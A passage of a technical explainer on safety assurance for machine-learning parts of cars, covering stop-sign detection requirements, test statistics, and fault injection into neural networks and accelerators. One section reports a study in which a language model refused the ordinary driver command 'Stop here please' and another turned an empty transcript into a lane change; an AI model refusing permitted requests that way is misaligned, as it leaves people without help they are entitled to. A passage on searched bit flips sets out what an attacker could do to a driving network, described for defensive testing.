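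A good overlap doesn't guarantee that SR3 is met either. If the car estimates its distance from a sign by the sign's size in the image, a box that is 5 percent too small in width and height makes a sign at 80 metres appear to be at 84. The IoU is still 0.90, but the error is more than three times what SR3 allows. Hawkins asks for a demonstration that any overlap poor enough to violate the mAP requirement also violates SR3. The safety argument depends on the converse, that every position error above 1.2 metres lowers the score.

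### Six features and 1,728 combinations

MLR2 extends the target to difficult conditions. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, but calls the list simplified. Five data requirements (DR) describe the images the team needs.

| | Requirement | How Hawkins checks it |
|---|---|---|
| DR1 | Images represent what the car's own camera will see | A different camera took them, but with comparable performance and the same resolution |
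| DR2 | All signs are ones found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that the UK doesn't use |
| DR3 | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | The team trains its labellers and checks random samples |
| DR4 | Every sign has the same number of images | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and drops surplus speed limits |
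| DR5 | Images cover every viable combination of the six features | There are too few with heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones |

DR1 requires only that the images be "sufficiently representative", and engineers could disagree about whether they are. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have neglected this problem, and proposes turning each property of a dataset into a measurable limit. For example, Germans drive on the right, so most signs in the German training images are on the wrong side of the picture for British roads, and none of the five requirements covers that. The usual remedy is to mirror the images, but that doesn't work for stop signs because it reverses the word on them.

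DR5 is more precise, but the collection is too small to meet it. The six features have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The collection has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, an average of about 1,200 per class. With that many stop-sign images, even if each showed a different combination, about 500 combinations would be missing. Covering every combination in every class would take at least 74,304 images. Some combinations may not be viable, which would reduce the number needed, but someone has to say which ones and why.

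Synthetic images can fill the gaps. Hawkins uses simple mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain, and people check a random sample of the AI-generated images. This makes it possible to formally meet DR5, but the evidence about heavy rain then depends on how closely the generated rain resembles real rain on a lens. People can't establish this by looking at samples, because a network may react to differences they don't notice.

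### Choosing a model, then checking it with fresh data

The team sets aside a fifth of the images in each class for its own tests. To save training time, it starts with a network from the perception system of an autonomous truck and trains many versions of it on the remaining images. From the versions that meet both MLR1 and MLR2 on the test images, it picks the one that best balances missed signs against false alarms, and records the reasons in a development log.

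Picking the best of many versions makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose a hundred versions each misread 5 percent of stop signs, and their mistakes are independent. On about 240 test images, each should make about twelve mistakes, but the luckiest will typically make about five, so the team will choose a version that appears to misread only 2 percent. In practice the versions make many of the same mistakes, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

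Verification therefore uses a third set of images, collected by people who took no part in development. Hawkins wants this set to include extra images at the extremes of the listed ranges, rather than equal numbers of each sign. It also includes combinations that experts consider hard for human drivers or earlier systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The team must avoid reusing these images for each new version of the network, or the set will become another test set for choosing between versions.

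Fog is especially difficult for the car's sensors, and Hawkins wants the detector to spot stop signs in it at least as well as a competent human driver. The team adds more and more artificial haze to the images until the network no longer meets its target. It does this with DeepCert, a method that supplies both test results and formal proofs. The chosen network keeps an mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5.

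That result doesn't yet show that the network satisfies MLR2. The requirement lists fog as none, low, medium or high, and Hawkins doesn't say where 0.5 lies on that scale. He reports no measurements of human drivers either.

Haze can be roughly converted to visibility if a haze of 0.5 means that half the light in each pixel comes from the haze. Meteorologists define visibility as, roughly, the distance at which 5 percent of the original contrast is left. The share left at distance *d* is then 0.05^(*d*/*V*), where *V* is the visibility. Half is left at 80 metres when visibility is about 350 metres, which is only moderate fog. When visibility is 100 metres, a sign 80 metres away has a haze of about 0.91, which falls to 0.5 only when the car is 23 metres from the sign. On these assumptions, the detector misses its target in thick fog over most of the distance that SR1 covers. For such a finding,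 Hawkins suggests renegotiating the requirement so that the car may drive itself only up to a certain level of fog.

### Boundary values for a photograph

ISO/PAS 8800 keeps the four ways of choosing test inputs from Part 6 of ISO 26262. Hawkins reports that engineers must use a suitable combination of requirements analysis, equivalence classes, boundary values and error guessing, and that each test case must have a pass criterion.

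Error guessing carries over most easily. The experts who suggest testing a half-hidden sign in fog are using their experience the same way a tester does when she thinks to check a frozen pedal sensor. The levels of the six features give equivalence classes, but nobody can guarantee that the network will respond the same way to two images in the same class.

A boundary value could mean an image at the end of a listed range, such as a sign that is 50 percent hidden. The pedal module's limit of 900 is a single number, so testing 900 and 901 settles what happens there. But a sign can be half hidden in countless ways, and it matters whether the branch covers the middle of the word or the rim. The end of a range also isn't always the hardest case. Hawkins lists glare angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees, and a sun directly behind the sign may be worse than one well to the side.

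The boundary can also mean the level of disturbance at which the network starts to fail, as in the haze test. This boundary shows how much margin is left, but it is a property of the trained network that nobody specified, and it will move when the team retrains. A tester of the pedal module looks for mistakes at a boundary that the requirement already defines, whereas a tester of the network has to find the boundary first and then judge whether it is acceptable.

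### How many tests a claimed error rate needs

Suppose a team tests the detector on *n* signs and it misses none. If its true miss rate is *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *p*, the team needs this chance to be at most 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

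The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

| Claimed miss rate | Tests without a miss |
|---|---|
| below 5% | 59 |
| below 1% | 299 |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| below 0.01% | 29,956 |

The team needs about 4.7/*p* tests in total to make the same claim if the detector misses one sign, and about 6.3/*p* if it misses two.

Fifty-nine tests without a miss are enough for SR1's 5 percent only if the tests are independent and resemble what the car will encounter. Fifty-nine frames of one sign, or fifty-nine copies of one photograph with different amounts of artificial haze, are closer to a single test. A result with no misses on a mixture of conditions supports a claim only about that mixture. To claim a miss rate below 5 percent separately for each of the 1,728 combinations, the team would need 1,728 × 59, or about 102,000,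 pictures of stop signs without a miss. If it covers only every pair of levels, it needs at least 16 combinations and so at least 944 pictures.

The calculation also gives a ceiling on the error rate, which is higher than the best estimate. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* how BMW gathered evidence for its first Level 3 system, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one of their simplified examples, a sensor misses none of 1,000 pedestrians. They estimate its average miss rate at 1 in 1,002, while the 95 percent ceiling is about 3 in 1,000.

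Their example goes on to show how a team can get by with far fewer tests. The car has three sensors of different kinds, and brakes if at least two of them detect the pedestrian. The other two sensors missed one and two of the same 1,000 pedestrians, so their estimated rates are 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake only if at least two sensors miss at once:

*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 0.000011

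Testing only the complete car, the team would need about 100,000 successful stops to arrive at the same estimate, a hundred times as many.

Again, the saving depends on independence, this time between the sensors. If thick fog hid the pedestrian from both the camera and the lidar in one of every 1,000 encounters, the car would fail at least that often, which is about 90 times the estimate. A thousand encounters would probably include at most one such case, so the test could easily miss the problem. Werling and colleagues call independence an assumption for a first analysis, and their framework includes a later analysis of how shared conditions affect the sensors' performance.

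### Where the targets come from

The hazard analysis in ISO 26262 produces an ASIL but not an acceptable number of missed stop signs, although Hawkins writes that an analysis in line with the standard determines that number. Werling and colleagues criticize ISO/PAS 8800 more broadly for assuming that someone has already broken down the whole vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for its components. ISO 21448 suggests doing this for cars with Level 3 automation or higher, but they find its guidance on how to do so vague.

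They consider the gap less serious when a driver is supervising. A lane-keeping system that gently leaves its lane once in 1,000 hours may be acceptable because the driver can correct it. Testers can demonstrate that rate on the road with about 3,000 hours of failure-free driving, by the 3/*p* rule. Without a supervising driver, the target rate has to be much lower, and the company has to derive it from a model of the whole system. BMW did this by simulation, using error rates estimated from experiments and field data.

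Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm worry about components that never get a target. They analyse a function that decides whether a car is on a road where the driver may take both hands off the wheel. If it mistakes an ordinary road beside a motorway for the motorway, the car may offer hands-free driving where it can't steer safely. Under ISO 26262 the hazard is rated only QM, the level below ASIL A, because the driver remains responsible. But severity and controllability are both above zero, so ISO 21448 still calls for an assessment of the remaining risk. They conclude that a QM rating doesn't justify skipping the analysis in ISO/PAS 8800.

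They then write requirements for this function that avoid some of the trouble with SR1. At least 99 percent of its answers must be right, and it may make no more than one false classification in ten hours of driving. At five answers a second, it gives 180,000 answers in ten hours, so the percentage alone would allow 1,800 wrong ones. A team would have to say what counts as one false classification. If every wrong answer counts, the false-classification limit is 1,800 times stricter than the percentage. If an unbroken run of wrong answers counts as one, the two limits together still permit a single mistake that lasts six minutes. To demonstrate the false-classification limit with 95 percent confidence, the team would need 30 hours of driving without a false classification.

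### AMLAS, the method behind the example

Much of Hawkins' example comes from an older method, set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). AMLAS is a process for building a safety case for a trained component in any industry, with reusable patterns for the argument. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that the safety requirements in AMLAS always concern performance and robustness, the same division as between MLR1 and MLR2. Hawkins also uses AMLAS's four criteria for data: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness.

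The example shows that AMLAS fits within ISO/PAS 8800, but another team could follow the same specification and produce a rather different argument. AMLAS is voluntary guidance for components trained on a fixed set of labelled examples, while ISO/PAS 8800 applies only to road vehicles and contains requirements that a company must meet to claim conformity. ISO/PAS 8800 also gives more detail than AMLAS on monitoring after release and on confidence in the software tools used for training.

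AMLAS has been in use longer. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from the process. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) object that producing so much evidence takes a lot of manual work with little tool support, and that the method concentrates on development and doesn't adequately cover systems that continue to learn on the road. They recommend writing possible counterarguments, or *defeaters*, into the safety case, so that the team must rebut each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. "Frame errors are not independent" would be a good defeater for SR1.

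The method also needs changes for networks that learn by trial and error. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to a simulated delivery vehicle that learns from rewards. The vehicle has no fixed dataset to check, because its actions determine what it sees next, so plans for training, testing and verification replace the three datasets. The safety requirements apply to whole journeys, because a single action is hard to call safe or unsafe. For example, the vehicle must spend no more than 20 time steps of a journey in a danger zone.

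### Language models in the car

Some car makers want to let drivers steer by voice, using a large language model to turn spoken requests into commands. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, concludes that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 are incomplete for this use.

One reason is that the car maker doesn't train the model. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a team to define a lifecycle for its data and trace each requirement on the data back to a safety requirement. A company that buys access to a general-purpose model has no control over the model's training data and little insight into how the model works. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the supplier may update the model without notice, which would leave the safety case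 describing a model that is no longer in use.

Another gap is *value alignment*, which ISO defines as behaviour that matches human values and what people intend the system to do. Feakins and colleagues found only a few short sections on it. ISO's suggestions include adversarial testing and specifying values. For a bought-in model, specifying values mostly means giving it written instructions, which nobody has yet shown to work well enough in a safety-critical system.

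The researchers tested Talk2Drive, an existing open-source program, with four language models that newer ones have since replaced. A person spoke 30 commands to each model, a speech recogniser transcribed them, and the model chose one of the car's prepared actions. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it couldn't assist with that request. In another run, the recogniser returned an empty transcript for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left. A conventional module would fail its robustness tests if it turned an empty input into a steering command.

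Response time was also a problem. The fastest model took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to action, and a car at 50 km/h travels 25 metres in that time. The slowest, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, once took 105 seconds. Newer models may well be faster and refuse less often, but access to the training data would still be a problem.

Feakins and colleagues present these results as proof that such failures can happen and make no claim about how often they do. Thirty commands are too few to support a stronger claim. Even if a model had handled all 30 correctly, we could conclude only that its error rate was probably below 10 percent.

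### The next edition

ISO marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026, and it remains in force in the meantime. ISO has abandoned the proposals for Parts 1 and 2 of a proposed replacement, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. The public record for Part 2 shows stage code 00.98, which means "proposal abandoned", and the date 16 March 2026.

Both were to be Publicly Available Specifications like the 2024 document, but ISO has since started again with full International Standards. It received the new proposal for general requirements, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), on 3 March and registered it as a project on 7 October, together with ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions and concepts.

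The 2024 specification deals mainly with machine learning, but gives no details on deep neural networks. In the new series, ISO plans to make Part 2 independent of any particular technology and to leave machine learning and worked applications to later parts. A team with a stop-sign detector will therefore need the 2024 text at least until one of those later parts appears.

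## Fault injection on a neural network that estimates battery charge

Hawkins' stop-sign example doesn't cover hardware faults. Car makers test for these with fault injection, which ISO highly recommends at the higher ASILs. The method is older than neural networks in cars, and the pedal module is an example of its use on ordinary software.

### A campaign on the pedal module

A fault injection *campaign* is a series of runs of the same program, each with a different fault. Testers start with a fault model, which *A Novel ISO 26262-Compliant Test Bench to Assess the Diagnostic Coverage* (2022) divides into what to inject, where and when. For the pedal module, the fault might be a single flipped bit, in any register or memory cell the module uses, at a random moment.

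The module also needs a workload, such as ten seconds in which the driver presses the pedal, holds it and lets go. Testers first run the workload without a fault and record the results as the reference run, or *golden run*. Then they repeat it with one fault per run and compare each result with the reference. Because a campaign needs many runs, they often use a simulated processor. On the 2022 test bench, 2,000 injections took about 31 seconds each, or 17 hours in total.

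Almeida, Silva and Cabral (2024), in *Virtualized Fault Injection Framework for ISO 26262-Compliant Digital Component Hardware Faults*, sort the runs into five classes:

- *Vanished*: the fault leaves no trace.
- *Output not affected*: some memory differs from the reference, but the program's steps and results are the same.
- *Output mismatch*: the program finishes without reporting an error, but the result is wrong.
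- *Unexpected termination*: the program stops early.
- *Hang*: the program is still running after twice the expected time.

The testers count the first two classes as safe and the other three as dangerous. They also record whether a safety mechanism detected the fault. For example, the pedal module might store the position twice and compare the copies before using them. An alarm from this comparison is useful only if it comes early enough to prevent harm, so the 2022 test bench ignores any detection after a set time limit.

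### One campaign, three coverage figures

*Diagnostic coverage* is the share of faults that a safety mechanism detects. Suppose 1,000 runs of the pedal module give these results:

| | Not detected | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 600 | 50 |
| Dangerous | 35 | 315 |

Almeida and colleagues say that ISO 26262 gives no explicit formula for coverage, and they offer two. The first subtracts the share of faults that are dangerous and undetected from one, which gives 1 − 35/1,000 = 96.5 percent. The second divides the detected dangerous faults by all dangerous faults, which gives 315/350 = 90 percent. The 2022 test bench divides all detected faults, safe or dangerous, by the number of runs, which gives 365/1,000 = 36.5 percent.

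The 90 percent figure is the most useful of the three, because harmless faults don't affect it. If the testers injected another 1,000 faults into memory that the module never reads, the first figure would rise to 98.25 percent and the third would fall to 18.25 percent, though the module would be as safe as before.

Even the 90 percent depends on which faults the testers chose. Suppose the module detected 198 of 200 dangerous faults in stored data (99 percent) and 117 of 150 in the program counter (78 percent), the register that holds the address of the next instruction. If program-counter faults make up three quarters of the dangerous faults on the road, the real coverage is 0.25 × 99 + 0.75 × 78, or about 83 percent. The campaign can't show how common each kind of fault is on the road. According to the 2022 study, those proportions have to come from the chip maker's safety manual or the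 literature.

In *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms*, Nabil, Saied and colleagues describe a fault injection campaign at Siemens on a small controller that passes data between a processor and other chips. They picked 41 critical signals and fixed each one at 0 and then at 1, for a total of 82 faults. The software had three checks: a checksum on each message, a comparison of the data sent with the data the other chip sent back, and a time limit.

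| Check | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| Checksum | 48.7% |
| Comparison | 65.0% |
| Time limit | 44.0% |
| Checksum and time limit | 91.4% |
| Comparison and time limit | 96.3% |

The checksum and the time limit detect almost entirely different faults, since their separate detection rates add up to 92.7 percent and together they detect 91.4 percent. A checksum can detect a corrupted message but not a missing one. The best pair missed three of the 82 faults. With so few faults, each one changes the result by more than a percentage point. The result also gives all 41 signals equal weight, regardless of how often each would fail in a car.

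Nabil and colleagues ran the controller's circuit design on a hardware emulator and the software on a simulated processor. This setup was about 1,000 times faster than simulating the whole chip in detail, and it let them test the software before the chip existed.

### What a wrong charge estimate can do

Skoglund and colleagues applied fault injection to a neural network that estimates an electric car's *state of charge*, the remaining charge as a percentage of the battery's capacity. No sensor measures this directly. Conventional software estimates it by adding up the current that flows in and out, by looking up the charge that corresponds to the battery's voltage at rest, or by using a physical model of the cells.

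A wrong estimate can leave a driver stranded, but it is most dangerous when it is too low during charging, because the car may then keep charging a full battery. Overcharging heats the cells and breaks down the liquid inside them. In extreme cases it causes thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up the reactions that produce it. The worst hazard that Skoglund and colleagues consider is gas from the battery entering the passenger compartment.

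They assign the trained network and the AI system around it to ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 26262 covers the complete vehicle function and all the conventional parts, including those inside the AI system, such as a programmed routine that prepares the sensor readings for the network.

One of the conventional parts is a monitor that reads the voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate to prevent thermal runaway. Because the monitor is simple, engineers can develop it to a high ASIL with established methods. But the network is free of safety requirements only if the monitor can intervene whenever the network fails dangerously. Skoglund and colleagues have not yet tested the monitor. Voltage and temperature are also two of the network's three inputs, so unless the monitor has its own sensors, a faulty voltage reading could cause errors in both.

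### 372 stuck bits

The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of network that carries information forward from earlier readings. It takes voltage, current and temperature, and makes one estimate of the battery's charge from each block of 300 time steps. Other researchers had trained it on six discharge cycles of a lithium-ion cell, and Skoglund and colleagues tested it at room temperature.

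The experiments used *stuck-at* faults, which hold one bit at 0 or 1 throughout the discharge. Each input reading was a 64-bit number scaled to between 0 and 1. The experiments left out the first two bits because changing them could produce numbers so large that the program would stop with an error. Testing both stuck values on each of the remaining 62 bits for all three inputs took 372 experiments.

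To measure the damage, they compared the estimates with and without the fault using the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √( Σ (*faulty estimate* − *fault-free estimate*)² / *n* )

Faults in the voltage readings caused the largest errors in the estimated charge, followed by faults in current and then temperature. The size of the change in the input doesn't explain this order, because bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature readings more than the other two inputs, yet those faults changed the estimates least.

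The effect of a stuck bit also depended on how full the battery was. Each reading is stored as a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that sets its digits. For a reading of 0.8, the last two exponent bits (bits 11 and 12) are 1 and 0. If bit 12 sticks at 1, the reading doubles to 1.6, but if bit 11 sticks at 1, nothing changes. For a reading of 0.4, the two bits are 0 and 1, so bit 12 sticking at 1 changes nothing, while bit 11 sticking at 1 raises the reading to 1.6. The scaled temperature stayed close to one throughout, so of these two bits, only bit 12 affected it. The scaled voltage fell below 0.5 as the battery emptied, and bit 11 caused large errors from about 44 percent charge down.

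A range check would catch both of these examples, because no scaled reading should exceed one. But it would miss many bits stuck at 0. If bit 11 sticks at 0, for example, a reading of 0.8 becomes 0.2, which is in range but wrong. This error is worrying for voltage, because a low voltage normally means a low charge, and underestimating the charge is the dangerous error.

RMSE is a poor measure of that danger. Squaring removes the sign, so an estimate that is 10 points too low counts the same as one that is 10 points too high. Averaging also hides short failures. If one estimate in 100 is off by 50 points and the rest don't change, the RMSE is 5, the same as for a harmless-looking error of 5 points in every estimate.

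The faults may not be typical of cars either. A sensor's converter usually delivers a whole number of perhaps 12 bits, which the software scales later. If the top bit of that number sticks, the reading moves by half the measuring range, an error unlike any that a stuck exponent bit causes. Skoglund and colleagues list offsets and oscillating signals among the sensor failures that an assessor should consider, but they tested only stuck bits. The experiments do show that some sensor faults cause large errors in the network's output, so something else in the car has to detect those faults.

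### Learned, but possible to specify

Engineers can't interpret the charge estimator's model, but this is the only one of Salay and Czarnecki's two obstacles that applies to it. They can specify what the estimator should report, so nearly all the testing that ISO recommends still applies, which isn't true of a sign detector.

The number of inputs explains little of the difference. Each estimate uses 900 numbers, from three quantities over 300 time steps, which is only slightly fewer than the 1,024 pixels of a tiny grey image. But each of these numbers has a unit and a known range, and an engineer can say what a change of 0.1 volts means, whereas a single pixel means nothing without the pixels around it.

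Testers can measure a battery cell's true charge in a laboratory. They charge the cell fully, discharge it through an accurate current meter and subtract the charge removed from the full charge. A requirement might then be that the estimate stays within three percentage points of the measured value at any temperature from −20 to 50 °C and any current the car allows. This requirement covers inputs that nobody has collected yet, and testers can check it without labelling images.

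Physics also limits how fast a battery's true charge can change. A 75 kWh battery charging at 150 kW takes at least half an hour to fill, so its charge rises by at most about 0.06 percentage points a second. If the estimate jumps from 40 to 60 percent within a second, at least one of the two values is wrong. No such limit applies to recognising stop signs, because a sign can appear suddenly from behind a lorry.

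Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, wrote a requirement for another charge-estimating network as a formula:

‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ < δ ⟹ ‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖∞ < ε

Robustness requires that if noise changes every reading by less than δ, the estimate changes by less than ε. For each time step, the verification method calculates the range of estimates that the noise could produce and checks whether it lies within the permitted limits. The measure of robustness is the share of time steps that pass.

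Salay and Czarnecki would object that engineers should write conventional code for any safety requirement they can specify completely. But a programmer can know what the right answer is without knowing how to compute it from a car's imperfect sensors. If a current sensor reads half an ampere too high, a program that estimates the charge of a 200 ampere-hour battery by adding up the current drifts by a quarter of a percentage point an hour, or ten points in 40 hours of use. A network that also uses voltage and temperature may do better. The monitor is a compromise that uses the network for accuracy and programmed code to prevent the worst outcome.

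But a specification doesn't make the training data adequate. Batteries lose capacity with age, and the network's training data, six discharges of a single cell, covers little of what happens to a battery over ten years in a car. Skoglund and colleagues therefore want engineers to keep checking, once the cars are on the road, that the assumptions behind the training data still hold.

### Corrupted inputs

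Researchers use the terms "fault injection" and "robustness testing" for three kinds of experiment on networks: corrupting the inputs, flipping bits in the weights or the hardware, and making small random changes to the weights. A network can do well in one and badly in another.

Many tests of corrupted inputs use random noise instead of stuck bits. *StateFormer* (2026) presents a network that predicts a battery's charge and health. The paper simulates 50 cells at five temperatures from 25 to 45 °C, adds random noise of 1 to 5 percent to the current and voltage, and calls the network "highly robust to measurement noise".

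Noise of this kind is among the easiest disturbances to tolerate, because independent errors largely cancel over a long series. If each of 300 readings has 5 percent noise, their average is off by only about 0.3 percent. A constant offset of 1 percent doesn't cancel, so it shifts the average by the full 1 percent. The result therefore doesn't show how the network would handle the offsets and stuck signals on Skoglund and colleagues' list.

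Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a measure that gives a probable upper limit on a network's mean squared error for a given amount of random input noise. They treat the network as a black box, so a car maker could use the measure on a supplier's network.

### Why one bit can do so much harm

Faults inside the computer can change the weights or the *activations*, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) tests the two separately. A wrong activation usually affects one calculation, but a wrong weight stays in memory and affects the calculation for every input until the computer reloads the network.

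The harm a flipped bit does depends on its position. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. For a weight of 0.5, the stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary, which stands for 2^(126 − 127) = 2^(−1). Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2^127.

| Flipped bit | New weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 |
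| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 |

If the neuron multiplies this weight by an input of 0.2, the product should be 0.1. Flipping the weight's lowest fraction bit changes the product to 0.1008, which will rarely matter. Flipping its highest exponent bit changes the product to 3.4 × 10^37, which makes the other terms in the neuron's sum irrelevant. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) shows that flipping one fraction bit never changes a number by more than half its size. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) proves more generally that errors in the fraction stay bounded, while errors in the exponent can dominate everything else.

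Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 only shrinks a number towards zero, but flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 can make the number enormous. That bit is 0 in every weight with a magnitude below 2, which includes most weights, so about one bit in 16 in a typical network can cause this.

Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights and activations of ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. With one flip per billion bits, its accuracy hardly changed. With one per 100 million, most runs were still reasonably accurate but some collapsed, and with one per ten million, most had an accuracy near zero. These results roughly match the chance of flipping the highest exponent bit of at least one weight. ResNet-50 has about 25 million 16-bit weights, or 400 million bits, so one flip per 100 million bits makes four flips, and the chance is a little over 20 percent. One per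 ten million makes 40 flips, and the chance is over 90 percent.

Language models failed at error rates 100 to 1,000 times lower, which Ko and colleagues attribute to the way these models spread an error from word to word. But size may explain much of the difference. The larger of their two models has 8 billion weights, about 320 times as many as ResNet-50, so the same error rate produces about 320 times as many flips.

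The remedy resembles the pedal module's range check. The memory stores a little extra information about the range each number belongs in. If a number falls outside its range, the hardware replaces it with a typical value from that range. The network tolerates the small error that remains.

Whole-number weights also limit the damage. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) reports the effects of electromagnetic pulses aimed at chips running neural networks. A single pulse widened the range of one block of floating-point weights from [−1.04, 0.76] to about ±3.4 × 10^38. An 8-bit whole number has only 256 possible values, so no fault can push it beyond the smallest or largest of them.

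### Faults in the accelerator

Many networks run on *accelerators*, chips that mostly multiply and add. An accelerator for 8-bit numbers also needs larger registers, because the sum of many products doesn't fit into eight bits. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) flipped single bits in a simulated accelerator of this kind. Faults in the 8-bit registers hardly ever changed the network's answer, but for a simple network that reads handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the faults in the 32-bit registers that collect the sums changed it.

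For a second network that reads the same digits, the worst figure was only about 2.5 percent, which Jonckers and colleagues attribute to its greater redundancy. When they trained nearly the same network on small colour photographs, the figure rose to 30 percent. Even without faults, that network got only 70.8 percent of the photographs right, and a small disturbance can change an answer that was already uncertain. A chip maker therefore can't give a failure rate for an accelerator without knowing which network will run on it.

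Nabil and colleagues also injected faults into the design of an NVIDIA accelerator. One stuck signal lowered a photograph classifier's accuracy by about 10 percent, and 32 at once lowered it by 95 percent. The team had chosen critical signals, so an average fault would probably do less harm.

Tests with real radiation reveal faults that a simulation may leave out. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) exposed an accelerator to a proton beam while it repeatedly classified ten images. In one case, it gave 39 wrong answers in a row, each naming a class that none of the images belonged to. The answers arrived at the normal pace, so a time limit would not have caught the problem. Such failures began only when a wide beam also hit the memory and other circuits on the board, not when a narrower beam hit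 mainly the processor chip. The researchers were concerned with spacecraft, which face much stronger radiation than cars do. But a car's computer also depends on memory outside the accelerator, and a fault-injection campaign that covers only the accelerator would miss faults there.

### Random faults and the worst faults

A large network has so many bits that random injection may never find the dangerous ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, studied the network in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Common error-correcting memory repairs single flips, so they flipped two bits at a time and counted more than 53 billion possible pairs. If one pair in 10,000 were dangerous, 400 random trials would have only a 4 percent chance of including one.

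They therefore searched for harmful pairs. They ranked the weights by their influence on the predicted path, then tried individual bits in the top 100 to see which ones changed the path most. They also chose when to inject the faults, for example when the car was already close to the one ahead. Each table row with faults covers 400 simulated drives.

| Flipped bits | Moment | Too close to the car ahead | Left the lane |
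|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% |
| Random pair | random | 0.5% | 1% |
| Searched pair | random | 31% | 68% |
| Searched pair | chosen | 42.25% | 76% |

The comparison exaggerates the benefit of searching. The random trials flipped only sign bits, while the search could also flip exponent bits and often did. Two random flips anywhere in 32-bit weights would hit a highest exponent bit about 6 percent of the time, so such faults might well have caused more trouble than the table shows.

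Faults found by search can't be used to calculate diagnostic coverage, because they were chosen for the harm they do. They are useful for finding out which weights need protection and what an attacker who can flip bits might achieve. To estimate how often a car will fail by chance, testers still need random faults and realistic failure rates.

### Small changes to every weight

Some experimental chips store weights as electrical conductances, which are never exact. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) imitates this error by adding a small random amount to every weight of a photograph classifier. The first column gives the typical size of the change relative to the largest weight in the same group.

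| Change | Ordinary training | Training with 8% noise |
|---|---|---|
| none | 79.3% correct | 77.1% correct |
| 2% | 77.2% | 76.2% |
| 3% | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| 5% | 56.2% | 71.0% |
| 7% | 47.1% | 61.4% |

Training with noise lowers accuracy by about two points when the weights are exact and raises it by 14 when they are off by 7 percent. Jacobson and colleagues got the best results by training with more noise than they expected in use. But any network can tolerate only so much noise. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), accuracy fell almost to chance once the noise was much larger than the usual spread of the weights.

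Digital chips, which cars use today, store nearly all weights exactly but occasionally corrupt one badly. Good results with small random changes to all weights are therefore relevant to analogue chips, but are weak evidence of how a network would handle a flipped exponent bit.

### When the reference run is wrong

Most of these experiments compare a network's output under injected faults with its own output without faults. If the charge estimator reports 60 percent for a cold battery that is really at 80, the fault-free reference run contains the same error, so fault injection can't reveal it. A network that always output 50 percent, whatever its inputs, would have an RMSE of zero in all 372 of Skoglund and colleagues' experiments.

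The comparison can count a corrected answer as an error. Jonckers and colleagues' photograph classifier was wrong about 29 percent of the time without any fault. If a flipped bit corrected one of those wrong answers, their method would record a misclassification because the answer had changed.

Conventional software has the same problem. If a programmer leaves the brackets out of the pedal module's torque decision, the reference run uses the faulty decision too. Testers find such mistakes by comparing the program with its requirements. For the charge estimator, they can compare the estimates with the measured charge of batteries at different ages and temperatures.

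## Proofs about C code and proofs about neural networks

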